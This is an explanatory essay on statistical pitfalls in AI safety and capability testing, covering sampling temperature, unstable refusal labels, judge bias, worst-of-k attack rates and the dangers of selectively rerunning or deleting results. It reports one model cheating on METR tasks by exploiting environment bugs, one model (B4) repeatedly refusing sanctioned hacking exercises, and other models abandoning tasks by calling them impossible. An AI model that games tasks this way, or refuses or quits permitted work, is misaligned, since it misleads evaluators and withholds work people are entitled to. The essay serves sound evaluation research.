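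Temperature changes how often the less likely tokens come up. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, the program at temperature T draws it with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a response can open in only two ways, and at temperature 1 the model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10%, so the odds of refusal are 9 to 1. At temperature 0.7 the odds become 9^(1/0.7), or about 23 to 1, so the model complies about 4% of the time. At 0.3 they are about 1,500 to 1, and at zero the program always chooses refusal.

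Testing at temperature zero therefore makes results more repeatable, but it can change what the test estimates. In the example, the prompt would count as safe, although users who run the model at temperature 1 would get a harmful response one time in ten. Temperature can also change the average score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero, though another solved about 64% at both of its settings. Testers who want to know how a deployed model behaves should use the temperature at which people will run it.

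The rounding and batching effects described earlier still cause some differences at temperature zero. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) explain in *Safer or Luckier?* that these small effects change a model's choice only when two options were almost equally likely.

### How often the label changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts were plain requests from two public collections, with no added text to get around the models' training. Each model responded to each prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. In the October 2026 revision, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label, depending on the model.

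| Model | Responses that were refusals | Prompts with a changed label, 5 runs at temperature 0 | Prompts with a changed label, 5 runs at temperature 1 | Prompts with a changed label, all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

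A model with stable labels isn't necessarily a safe one. Gemma changed its responses least and also refused least often.

The share of prompts with a changed label rises with the number of runs. If a model complies with a prompt 2% of the time, five runs have a 10% chance of including a compliant response and 20 runs have a 33% chance. Readers therefore can't compare Larsen's 20-run figures with those from a five-run study.

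The share of prompts that change label also depends on which labels are used. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label, many of them between refusal and partial compliance. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A test without copyright requests would probably show fewer changes. The category figures are approximate because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword. The copyright, hacking and misinformation groups alone imply about 132 unstable prompts, more than Larsen reports for any of the models.

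For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single response got the same label as the majority of the 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. Among the five responses at each temperature, a single response matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that one run per prompt is often too few and recommends more runs at higher temperatures.

Larsen treats the majority label as the truth, which suits a tester who wants to sort prompts into those a model usually refuses and those it usually answers, but not one who wants to measure the rate of unsafe responses. If a model complies with a prompt in six runs out of 20, a majority vote records a refusal. On a test made up entirely of such prompts, voting would give an unsafe-response rate of zero when 30% of the responses were unsafe. Averaging the 20 runs gives 30%. A single run of the test also gives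 30% in expectation, but with less precision.

### From changed labels to changed rates

When labels change independently from prompt to prompt, changes towards compliance largely cancel changes towards refusal. In Larsen's data for Llama at temperature 1, a single response differed from the majority label on 9.7% of prompts. If a response differs from the model's usual label with probability q, its variance is at most q, so the average variance here is at most about 0.097. Although nearly a quarter of the 876 prompts changed label within five runs, sampling therefore gives the overall refusal rate a standard error of at most √(0.097/876), or about 1.1 points.

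Repeating the test is more likely to change the ranking of models with similar refusal rates. Llama's and Gemma's rates differ by 0.8 points. If one run of each has a standard error of about a point, a tester who ran each model once could put them in the wrong order up to 30% of the time. Qwen 3 refused 11 points more often than the next model, so one run would be enough to place it first on these prompts.

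Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found the same pattern in judge models. They asked 11 judges to choose the safer response in each of 2,303 pairs, and then repeated the task at temperature zero. GPT-4 Turbo changed its vote on 5.7% of the pairs, but a tested model's win rate changed by only 0.5 percentage points under this judge, and by at most 0.6 under any other.

Results from smaller tests vary more between runs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on similar themes, then subtracted the refusal rate on the harmless prompts from the rate on the harmful ones. This difference changed by 1 to 6 points when they reran a condition. On unencoded prompts, three of the models had differences of 79, 81 and 82 points, so a second run could easily reorder them. The fourth model's difference was 37 points, so a rerun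 could not plausibly move it out of last place.

They also simulated how far apart the refusal rates of four identical models would appear. On 100 harmful prompts, the highest and lowest rates typically differed by 8 points, compared with 57 for the real models. This comparison is useful when reading a leaderboard, because a table of four equally safe models will still show one in first place and one in last.

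### Separating the judge from the model

Some label changes come from random variation in the judge's verdicts. Testers can measure this by saving every response and running the judge on it again. Larsen did something similar by comparing the judge's labels for responses that happened to be identical. At temperature zero, Llama gave identical text with all five seeds for 643 of the 876 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to only one of these. Qwen 2.5 did so for 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them.

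The judge alone therefore caused the label to change on at least nine of the 81 prompts where Qwen 2.5's label changed at temperature zero. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other responses, it could account for about 50 of the 81. That figure is an extrapolation, because responses that repeat exactly may be easier or harder to judge than others. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

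Random judge error has little effect on the overall rate. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different verdicts on 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen responses. In a test of 876 prompts, this causes an extra standard error of at most 0.5 percentage points. More runs reduce it because each new response gets a new verdict.

A judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient causes a larger error, and repeating the test doesn't remove it. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. But the Llama judge labelled 13.0% of all the responses as full or partial compliance, while the Claude judge labelled 19.6% that way. Changing the judge moved the rate by 6.6 points, several times as much as rerunning the model would have.

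Neither figure is necessarily right, because Larsen had no human labels to check them against. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did have human labels, and their judges agreed with the majority of three annotators on only 62% to 71% of comparisons. The judges' verdicts also depended on wording unrelated to safety. When the researchers added an apology to the start of every response from one model and left the rest unchanged, its win rate rose by up to 15 points, depending on the judge. A model that apologises before complying may therefore look safer than one that complies without apologising. A panel of three judges with opposing biases was less sensitive to such wording but was still affected by it.

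### Repeated runs of an agent

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search command or a text editor. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs of the same agent. They measured these gaps in 60,000 *trajectories*, the full records of what an agent wrote and what its tools returned, from ten runs of each of 12 combinations of model, tools and temperature.

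The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so chance alone would produce gaps of this size. The gap also grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better figure to report.

Small differences between runs have more time to grow when the model is an agent. For one agent, two runs of the same task typically began to differ at the fifth token when the temperature was 1 and at the 56th when it was zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked only in the file where it expected to find the relevant code, and later put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved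 the problem.

These experiments measured capability and did not count unauthorised or harmful actions. Small differences would presumably grow in the same way in a test of agent misconduct, but the effect on the measured rate would depend on how common the misconduct is. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs on every task, its measured rate over 500 tasks has a standard error of only 0.6 percentage points, but that is nearly a third of the rate.

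Two agents with similar average scores can differ considerably over several attempts. DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1, the agent described earlier, rose from 34.4% to 52.9% when any success in five attempts counted. With the same tools, Devstral-2 at temperature zero rose from 35.4% to 60.3%. Bjarnason and colleagues also report the share of problems that an agent solves on all five attempts, which was only 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview. For a safety test, the equivalent would be the share of prompts that a model handles safely every time.

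### Average rates and repeated attempts

If a model responds unsafely to a prompt with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe response in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after five attempts, 10% after ten and 63% after 100. The attempts are independent if each starts a new conversation. This calculation no longer holds if the attacker learns from earlier failures or the provider blocks the account.

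A *worst-of-k* rate counts a prompt as unsafe if any of its k responses is unsafe. It suits tests for persistent attackers, while the average rate is better when many users each ask once. Testers can use either, as long as they use the same one for every model. Comparing one model's average rate with another's worst-of-100 rate mostly measures the difference between one attempt and 100.

Worst-of-k differs from best-of-K reporting because the tester fixes k in advance, gives every prompt k attempts and reports k. It also differs from rerunning only the prompts with bad results, where whether a prompt gets another attempt depends on its earlier result.

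"Worst of five" can also mean the highest unsafe-response rate among five complete runs of the test, which is usually much lower than the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response in five. In the earlier example of 400 prompts, the average unsafe-response rate is 10%, and the variance per item is 0.05 from prompts and 0.04 from sampling. The worst of five complete runs averages about 11.2%. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe response in five is about 20% if each prompt's probability of an unsafe response is drawn from a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

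The ranking of two models can reverse as k increases. Suppose model A responds unsafely 80% of the time to 20 of the 400 prompts and never to the others. Model B responds unsafely 2% of the time to 200 of the prompts and never to the rest.

| Attempts per prompt (k) | Model A, prompts with an unsafe response | Model B, prompts with an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
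| 10 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 43.4% |

Model A looks four times as dangerous as B with one attempt per prompt, but B looks nearly nine times as dangerous as A with 100. Further attempts hardly affect A's result because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts, while B has a small chance of failing on each of half the prompts. Across all 100 attempts, A still produces four times as many unsafe responses as B. A provider worried about ordinary use might therefore prefer B, while one worried about persistent attackers would prefer A.

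Testers have to apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results. If they put model A's average rate of 4% into the formula, they would predict a worst-of-100 rate of 98% instead of 5%.

They don't know the true p for each prompt either, so they have to estimate the worst-of-k rate from a limited number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for this. If c of m responses to a prompt succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a success is

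1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With two unsafe responses in ten runs and k = 5, this gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The average over prompts is an unbiased estimate of the worst-of-k rate, but k can't be larger than m. Ten runs per prompt therefore can't give a worst-of-100 rate without further assumptions about how p varies between prompts.

The absence of unsafe responses in a few runs is weak evidence that a model will respond safely over many attempts. A model that responds unsafely 1% of the time has an 82% chance of giving no unsafe responses in 20 runs. Larsen estimated that an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get a compliant response, but this estimate covers only the 454 of 3,504 prompt-model pairs with at least one such response in the 20 runs. It excludes pairs for which compliance was too rare to appear in those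 runs, so it understates the number of attempts needed across the full set.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions under which a comparison of attack success rates supports a claim about safety. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the estimands are worth comparing. To check this, testers have to specify what counts as a success, which population of harmful goals they mean, and what resources the attacker has, including the number of attempts. The second, *measurement validity*, is that the reported rates accurately measure those estimands.

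Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison of two attack methods on a Llama 2 model. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%, so the researchers concluded that the new method was more effective. But the new method generated 392 responses to each prompt, using 49 combinations of sampling settings, and was judged on the response that a scoring model rated most harmful. The older method generated only one response to each prompt. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older method 392 attempts as well.

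They then tested whether the sampling settings mattered by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it slightly above zero on others. This matters because the same average can produce very different results over repeated attempts. If 20% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, only 20% will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, the average is still 20%, but nearly every prompt will succeed at least once.

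Measurement can fail even when the estimands match, for example because the prompts are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that another study had treated as harmful. They found that full compliance would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is therefore not evidence that a model is unsafe.

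The judge can also make equally safe models look different. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from the paper, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

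Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Testing each model many more times would only have measured each judge's ranking more precisely.

False positives matter more as k, the number of attempts per prompt, increases. Suppose a model never responds unsafely, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses. With one attempt per prompt, the model's measured rate of unsafe responses is 0.5%. With 100 attempts, about 39% of prompts will have at least one false positive, if the judge's errors are independent.

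*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers collected responses from four models under several attack methods, one of which made up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. Human reviewers checked 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, rated only 1,437 (22%) of them as harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the ratings matches these counts.

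The paper also reports that four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, on these responses. That figure probably understates how accurate judges are in ordinary tests, because the researchers left out every response that the first judge had considered safe, including all the plain refusals that most judges would get right. The selection matters less for a worst-of-k rate, which depends on the flagged responses. A tester can therefore correct many of the errors by having people check the flagged responses to each prompt until they confirm one as harmful or have checked them all. The tester should do this for every model in the comparison, since a judge may be less accurate on one model's responses than on another's.

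## Removing items and runs after results are known

Testers who check the results of a safety test sometimes find a harmless prompt among the harmful ones, a run that crashed, or a model that broke the test's rules. Deleting the prompt or repeating the run can make a comparison more accurate. But the testers already have the results, so they know, or could easily find out, which model each change would help. Subsets that testers choose beforehand don't have this problem. An exclusion made after the results are known needs a reason that would have applied equally if the model had responded the other way.

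### Rerunning only the unsafe responses

Suppose model A always responds unsafely to 10% of the prompts and never to the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of responding unsafely to each prompt. Both have an unsafe-response rate of 10%. A tester who suspects that some of the unsafe responses were flukes reruns each of them once and keeps the second response. Model A responds unsafely again every time, so its rate stays at 10%. Model B responds unsafely again only one time in ten, so its rate falls to 1%, and it now looks ten times as safe as A even though the tester applied the same rule to both.

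If a model responds unsafely to a prompt with probability p, the rule records an unsafe response only when two in a row are unsafe, which has probability p². The average of p² over all prompts equals the variance of p between prompts plus the square of the average p. The variance is 0.09 for model A and zero for model B, so their recorded unsafe rates are 10% and 1%. In the earlier example of 400 prompts, where this variance was 0.05, the same rule would lower the rate from 10% to 6%.

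| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every first response | 10% | 10% |
| Rerun unsafe responses once, keep the second | 10% | 1% |
| Rerun unsafe responses up to twice, stop at a safe one | 10% | 0.1% |
| Rerun safe responses once, keep the second | 10% | 19% |
| Rerun every response once, average the two | 10% | 10% |

The 1% is correct as the rate at which B responds unsafely twice in a row, and a tester who cares about that rate can report it as such. A tester who wants to find out whether the first results were flukes should use the last rule in the table, which requires 400 extra responses per model instead of about 40.

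Developers can make the same mistake with whole tests by rerunning a failed test until it passes. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its rate on a fixed set of 400 prompts is 10% or lower, and the model's true rate on those prompts is 11%. With the earlier sampling variance of 0.04 per item, a single run has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the model passes about 16% of the time. Allowing one rerun raises the chance of passing to 29%, and allowing up to four raises it to 58%.

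### Why the same rule can favour one model

Deleting runs can bias a result in much the same way as repeating them. If testers keep a share u of the unsafe responses and a share s of the safe ones, the measured unsafe-response rate is

p·u / (p·u + (1−p)·s).

If testers delete the same share of unsafe and safe responses (u = s), the measured unsafe rate equals the true rate p, however many runs they delete. If the shares differ, the measured rate is wrong by an amount that depends on the model. Suppose testers delete every response that exceeds a time limit. A refusal usually takes a sentence or two, whereas a harmful answer may go on for pages. If model A writes long harmful answers and loses 30% of its unsafe responses but none of its safe ones, its measured rate falls from 10% to 7.2%. If model B writes short answers and loses none, its rate stays at 10%. This error occurs even if the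 testers use the same time limit for both models and set it months in advance.

Automatic retries can cause the same problem. Suppose a provider's safety filter replaces half of all unsafe responses, chosen at random, with an error message, and the testing software repeats any request that returns an error, up to ten times. Of the original two models, A is unsafe on a fixed tenth of the prompts, and B is unsafe a tenth of the time on every prompt. A user who asks once would get an unsafe response from either model 5% of the time. With retries, A keeps responding unsafely to the same prompts until the filter misses a response, so its measured rate is almost exactly 10%. B usually responds safely on the second attempt, so its measured rate is about 5.3%.

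### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how one group of runs was treated. METR measures capability by the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

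Sol often cheated on these tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. It then calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
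|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

Discarding left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. An invented example with ten runs at each of three task lengths shows why losing that data matters.

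| Task length | Proper successes | Proper failures | Cheating runs | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 32 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | no data | 100% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops below 50% somewhere between two-hour and eight-hour tasks, and a straight line fitted on a logarithmic scale of task length puts the crossing at about six hours. Discarding the cheating runs removes the long tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50%. The success rate is then still 67% at the longest length with any data, so the analyst has to extend the line past that point. This gives about 22 hours, but a slightly different slope would give a very different answer. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50%.

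The runs that remain may also be unrepresentative. If a model is more likely to cheat when it is stuck, discarding the cheating runs mostly removes runs that would otherwise have failed, so the success rate on the rest is too high. METR's post doesn't establish whether Sol behaved this way.

The highest and lowest figures can serve as approximate bounds. For each cheating run, nobody knows whether Sol would have completed the task by permitted means. Counting all these runs as failures assumes it never would have, and counting them all as successes assumes it always would have. Any other assumption gives a success rate between the two at every task length. The horizon will usually fall between the two figures but isn't guaranteed to, because changing a result on a short task also changes the slope of the fitted curve.

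These bounds do not account for chance in the other runs, and the lower figure's own interval extends down to five hours. The bounds also depend on METR having found all the cheating. Any cheating it missed counts as success in all three calculations, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

Whether the bounds matter depends on the estimand. If the estimand is how often Sol completes a task within the rules, a cheating run is a failure and the estimate is 11.3 hours. The wide range matters for estimating what Sol could do with no opportunity to cheat. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the 11.3 hours may partly reflect how METR phrased its tasks.

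METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Their agreement required OpenAI to approve the post and allowed it to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A right to block publication could itself cause selection bias if developers used it mainly against unfavourable results.

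### Auditing only the problems that models fail

Testers can also remove items for every model at once. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 500 programming problems on which Bjarnason and colleagues ran their agents. Each problem has hidden tests that check the model's solution. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these problems, and another team checked every fault they reported.

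The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test program required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

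These faults give OpenAI a good reason to distrust the scores, but deleting the faulty problems would have created a new error. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, and all 82 faulty ones are among its 100 failures. Deleting the 82 would raise its score from 80% to 95.7% (400 of 418), although the model has not solved anything new.

Deleting the problems gives the same score as assuming that the model would have solved 95.7% of them if their tests had been sound. It might have solved none or all of them, so its score on a repaired set of 500 could be anywhere from 80% to 96.4%, and the score after deletion is close to the top of that range. The 95.7% assumption is probably too generous, because problems that a strong model repeatedly fails may well be harder than average even without their faults.

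The audit could also find only tests that wrongly reject correct solutions. Faulty tests can also accept wrong solutions, but these are counted among a model's successes, and OpenAI's reviewers did not examine the 362 problems that o3 consistently solved. If a full audit found that 30 of the model's 400 successes were wrong, the bounds would fall to 74% and 90.4%.

An audit that reviews only one model's failures can also favour that model. Suppose models A and B each solve 400 of 500 problems. On 20 problems, the tests wrongly reject A's solution but accept B's, and on another 20 they do the reverse. If reviewers examine only A's failures, they find and delete the first 20 problems. Model A then scores 400 out of 480 (83.3%) and B scores 380 out of 480 (79.2%). A full audit would have deleted all 40 problems and left both models with 380 out of 460.

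Contamination, meaning that a model saw the problems or solutions during training, can make the effect even more uneven. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden test required but the problem description omitted. Suppose all 31 were among the 82 faulty problems, a rival solved none of the 82, and both models solved 400 problems in total. Of the 418 problems left after deletion, GPT-5.2 would have solved 369 (88.3%) and the rival 400 (95.7%). Deletion would therefore separate two models that had tied, although the new ranking might be more accurate.

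OpenAI did not publish a score on the remaining 418 problems. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, then selected 500. In its 2026 contamination check, it had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the set, whether or not a model had solved it. Reviewing the hidden tests of all 500 problems as thoroughly as those of the failures would have taken at least 3,000 expert reviews instead of about 830, which may be why OpenAI started with the failures.

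### Repairing items in the whole set

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, handled a similar problem differently in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 are the base set, and Tier 4 is the hardest part. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing any new scores.

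The corrected version of FrontierMath appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4. It also removed five problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4, leaving 338.

Epoch repaired 135 of the 147 faulty problems, so most of them still count towards a model's score. Removal matters more in Tier 4, which lost seven of its 50 problems. A model that had solved 20 of the 50, but none of the seven removed, would rise from 40% to 46.5% through the removals alone.

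Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the FrontierMath review and that model rankings stayed similar. The general rise is not a sign of a biased review, because correcting mistakes in the official answers should raise scores even if the reviewers ignore the results. A FrontierMath answer is usually a specific number or formula, so a mistake in the official answer will almost always cause a correct response to be marked wrong and hardly ever cause a wrong response to be marked correct.

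Epoch reviewed the whole benchmark, which avoids the main weakness of auditing only the problems that models failed. But its notices do not state how many people reviewed each problem, the standard for removing a problem instead of repairing it, or whether the reviewers knew which problems each model had solved. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the reviewers looked harder at problems the best models had failed.

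Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents an earlier, smaller correction from January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the saved answers and found that five model configurations had solved it. Regrading saved answers is the best remedy when only the grading is wrong, because it avoids generating new responses, which could change the result by chance.

The other problem had a faulty statement, so the models had to attempt a corrected version. Epoch reran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, which meant solving at least five of the 48 private problems, and two of them solved the corrected version. This is a mild form of conditional rerun, because Epoch reran all the models above the threshold whether or not they had previously got this problem right, and one problem can change a score by at most 2.1 points. Models below the threshold would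 probably have failed the problem anyway.

### What changes in a safety test

SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both measure capability, but the advice to review every item and to prefer regrading over rerunning applies equally to safety tests. Testers have a reason to look for faults in the prompts that gave results they didn't want. These are the prompts the model answered if a developer wants a low unsafe-response rate, or the prompts on which an attack failed if a researcher wants to show that the attack works.

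Suppose 100 of 400 prompts are not clearly harmful, like several of the political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. A model complies with 20 of these and with 20 of the 300 clearly harmful prompts, so its measured unsafe-response rate is 10%. If the developer reviews only the 40 prompts that the model complied with and deletes the 20 that are not clearly harmful, the rate falls to 20 out of 380, or 5.3%. Reviewing all 400 prompts and deleting all 100 that are not clearly harmful would give 20 out of 300, or 6.7%. The partial review makes the model look too safe because its refusals of the other 80 still count as safe responses.

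The effect of missing responses depends on what the test measures. In a capability test, marking a blank response as incorrect is cautious because it can only understate what the model can do. In a test of harmful requests, an automatic judge will probably label a blank response safe because it contains nothing harmful, which makes the model look better. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model that crashes during a hacking task gets a low score, which can understate its ability and make it look safer.

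### Faults that can justify a rerun

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for such faults in 6,390 *transcripts*, or complete logs of agent runs. The transcripts came from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then used a program to measure the length and composition of all the transcripts, and searched some of them for particular kinds of message, using keywords and another language model.

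The most serious fault concerned a model the institute calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted this text as an answer, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its low score therefore didn't show whether it could have solved those tasks.

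Other models stopped working without openly refusing. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, and then made few further tool calls. In three models, fewer than 75% of messages included a tool call, although the software was built to receive one in nearly every message. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the testers had set it to "high".

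Reading only failed runs at first could have made the search one-sided, as in the SWE-bench audit. The later checks partly corrected for this. The institute searched the whole set for very short transcripts, which would have revealed a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none. It also ran its language-model checks on ten solved and ten unsolved tasks. It did not delete or rerun anything as a result, and it couldn't tell from these data how much better B4 would have done without the refusals.

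A refusal is part of the model's behaviour, so it does not justify repeating single runs. It counts as a result when testers want to know how the released model behaves. To find out what the model could do for someone who got around its refusals, testers can change the prompt or the agent software, but they should then repeat all the attempts, not only the refused ones. If B4 had solved 20% of its attempts and refused 30%, discarding the refusals would give a success rate of 29%. Its rate would be 50% if it would have solved every attempt it refused.

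Purely technical faults are a better reason for a rerun. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI traced differences in scores to rate limits, empty or truncated responses, and settings that a provider transmitted incorrectly. Bugs in the test environment can also prevent an agent from finishing a task. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for o3 and o4-mini. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

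Even with technical faults, testers need to ask whether the model's response could have caused the fault.

| Fault | Could the response have caused it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The server is unreachable | Rarely | Retry a fixed number of times and report the count |
| A response times out or hits a length limit | Often, because long responses take more time | Raise the limit and rerun every item for every model |
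| The test environment crashes | Sometimes, if the agent's own actions crashed it | Repair it and rerun that task for every model |
| The judge or grader is wrong | No new response is needed | Regrade all saved responses from every model |
| The provider's filter blocks a response | Yes | Keep the run and report blocked responses separately |
| The model refuses or breaks the rules | Yes | Keep the run and report the alternative ways of counting it |

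Epoch AI shows how a tester can report faults that remain after retries. When Gemini models had an unusual number of connection errors, Epoch retried each affected problem at least ten times, marked it incorrect if every attempt failed, and published the count. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 19%, with three marked incorrect because of connection errors. Grok 4 solved one and had connection errors on eight, most or all of which Epoch marked incorrect. Even if Grok 4 had solved all eight, its total would have been at most nine, so the errors couldn't have changed which model was ahead. Epoch also raised its token limit tenfold between the two tests, so the models weren't tested under equal conditions.

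The company hosting a DeepSeek model had a very high error rate, so Epoch instead took a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and retried each until it completed. This gave a larger standard error than the full set would have, but the sample did not depend on which problems completed. Keeping only the completed problems from a full run could have favoured those with short answers. Retrying until completion can still favour short responses to a given problem if long ones cause more errors.

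Since November 2025, Epoch has accepted a FrontierMath run if up to 2% of its samples fail, because the effect is usually well within the standard error. A safety test for rare violations would need a stricter limit. If a model responds unsafely to 1% of prompts, a test with 400 prompts will produce four unsafe responses on average. A 2% allowance would let testers lose eight responses, which could include all four unsafe ones.

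### An exclusion procedure

Testers who expect to remove or repeat anything could proceed as follows.

1. Before the test, write down which faults justify a rerun, a repair or a deletion, how to detect each one, and how many retries to allow.
2. Save every response, including those from crashed and repeated runs.
3. Apply the automatic checks to all runs of all models, whether the responses were safe or unsafe.
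4. Review items without looking at any responses. If the budget is too small for all of them, review a random sample, or choose equal numbers at random from those that each model passed and failed.
5. Have at least two people judge each doubtful run without knowing the model or the score, and record their reasons.
6. If a fault affects an item itself, repair or delete the item for every model. If it affects only the grading, regrade the saved responses.
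7. Publish the number of exclusions for each model and reason, and report all results with and without them.

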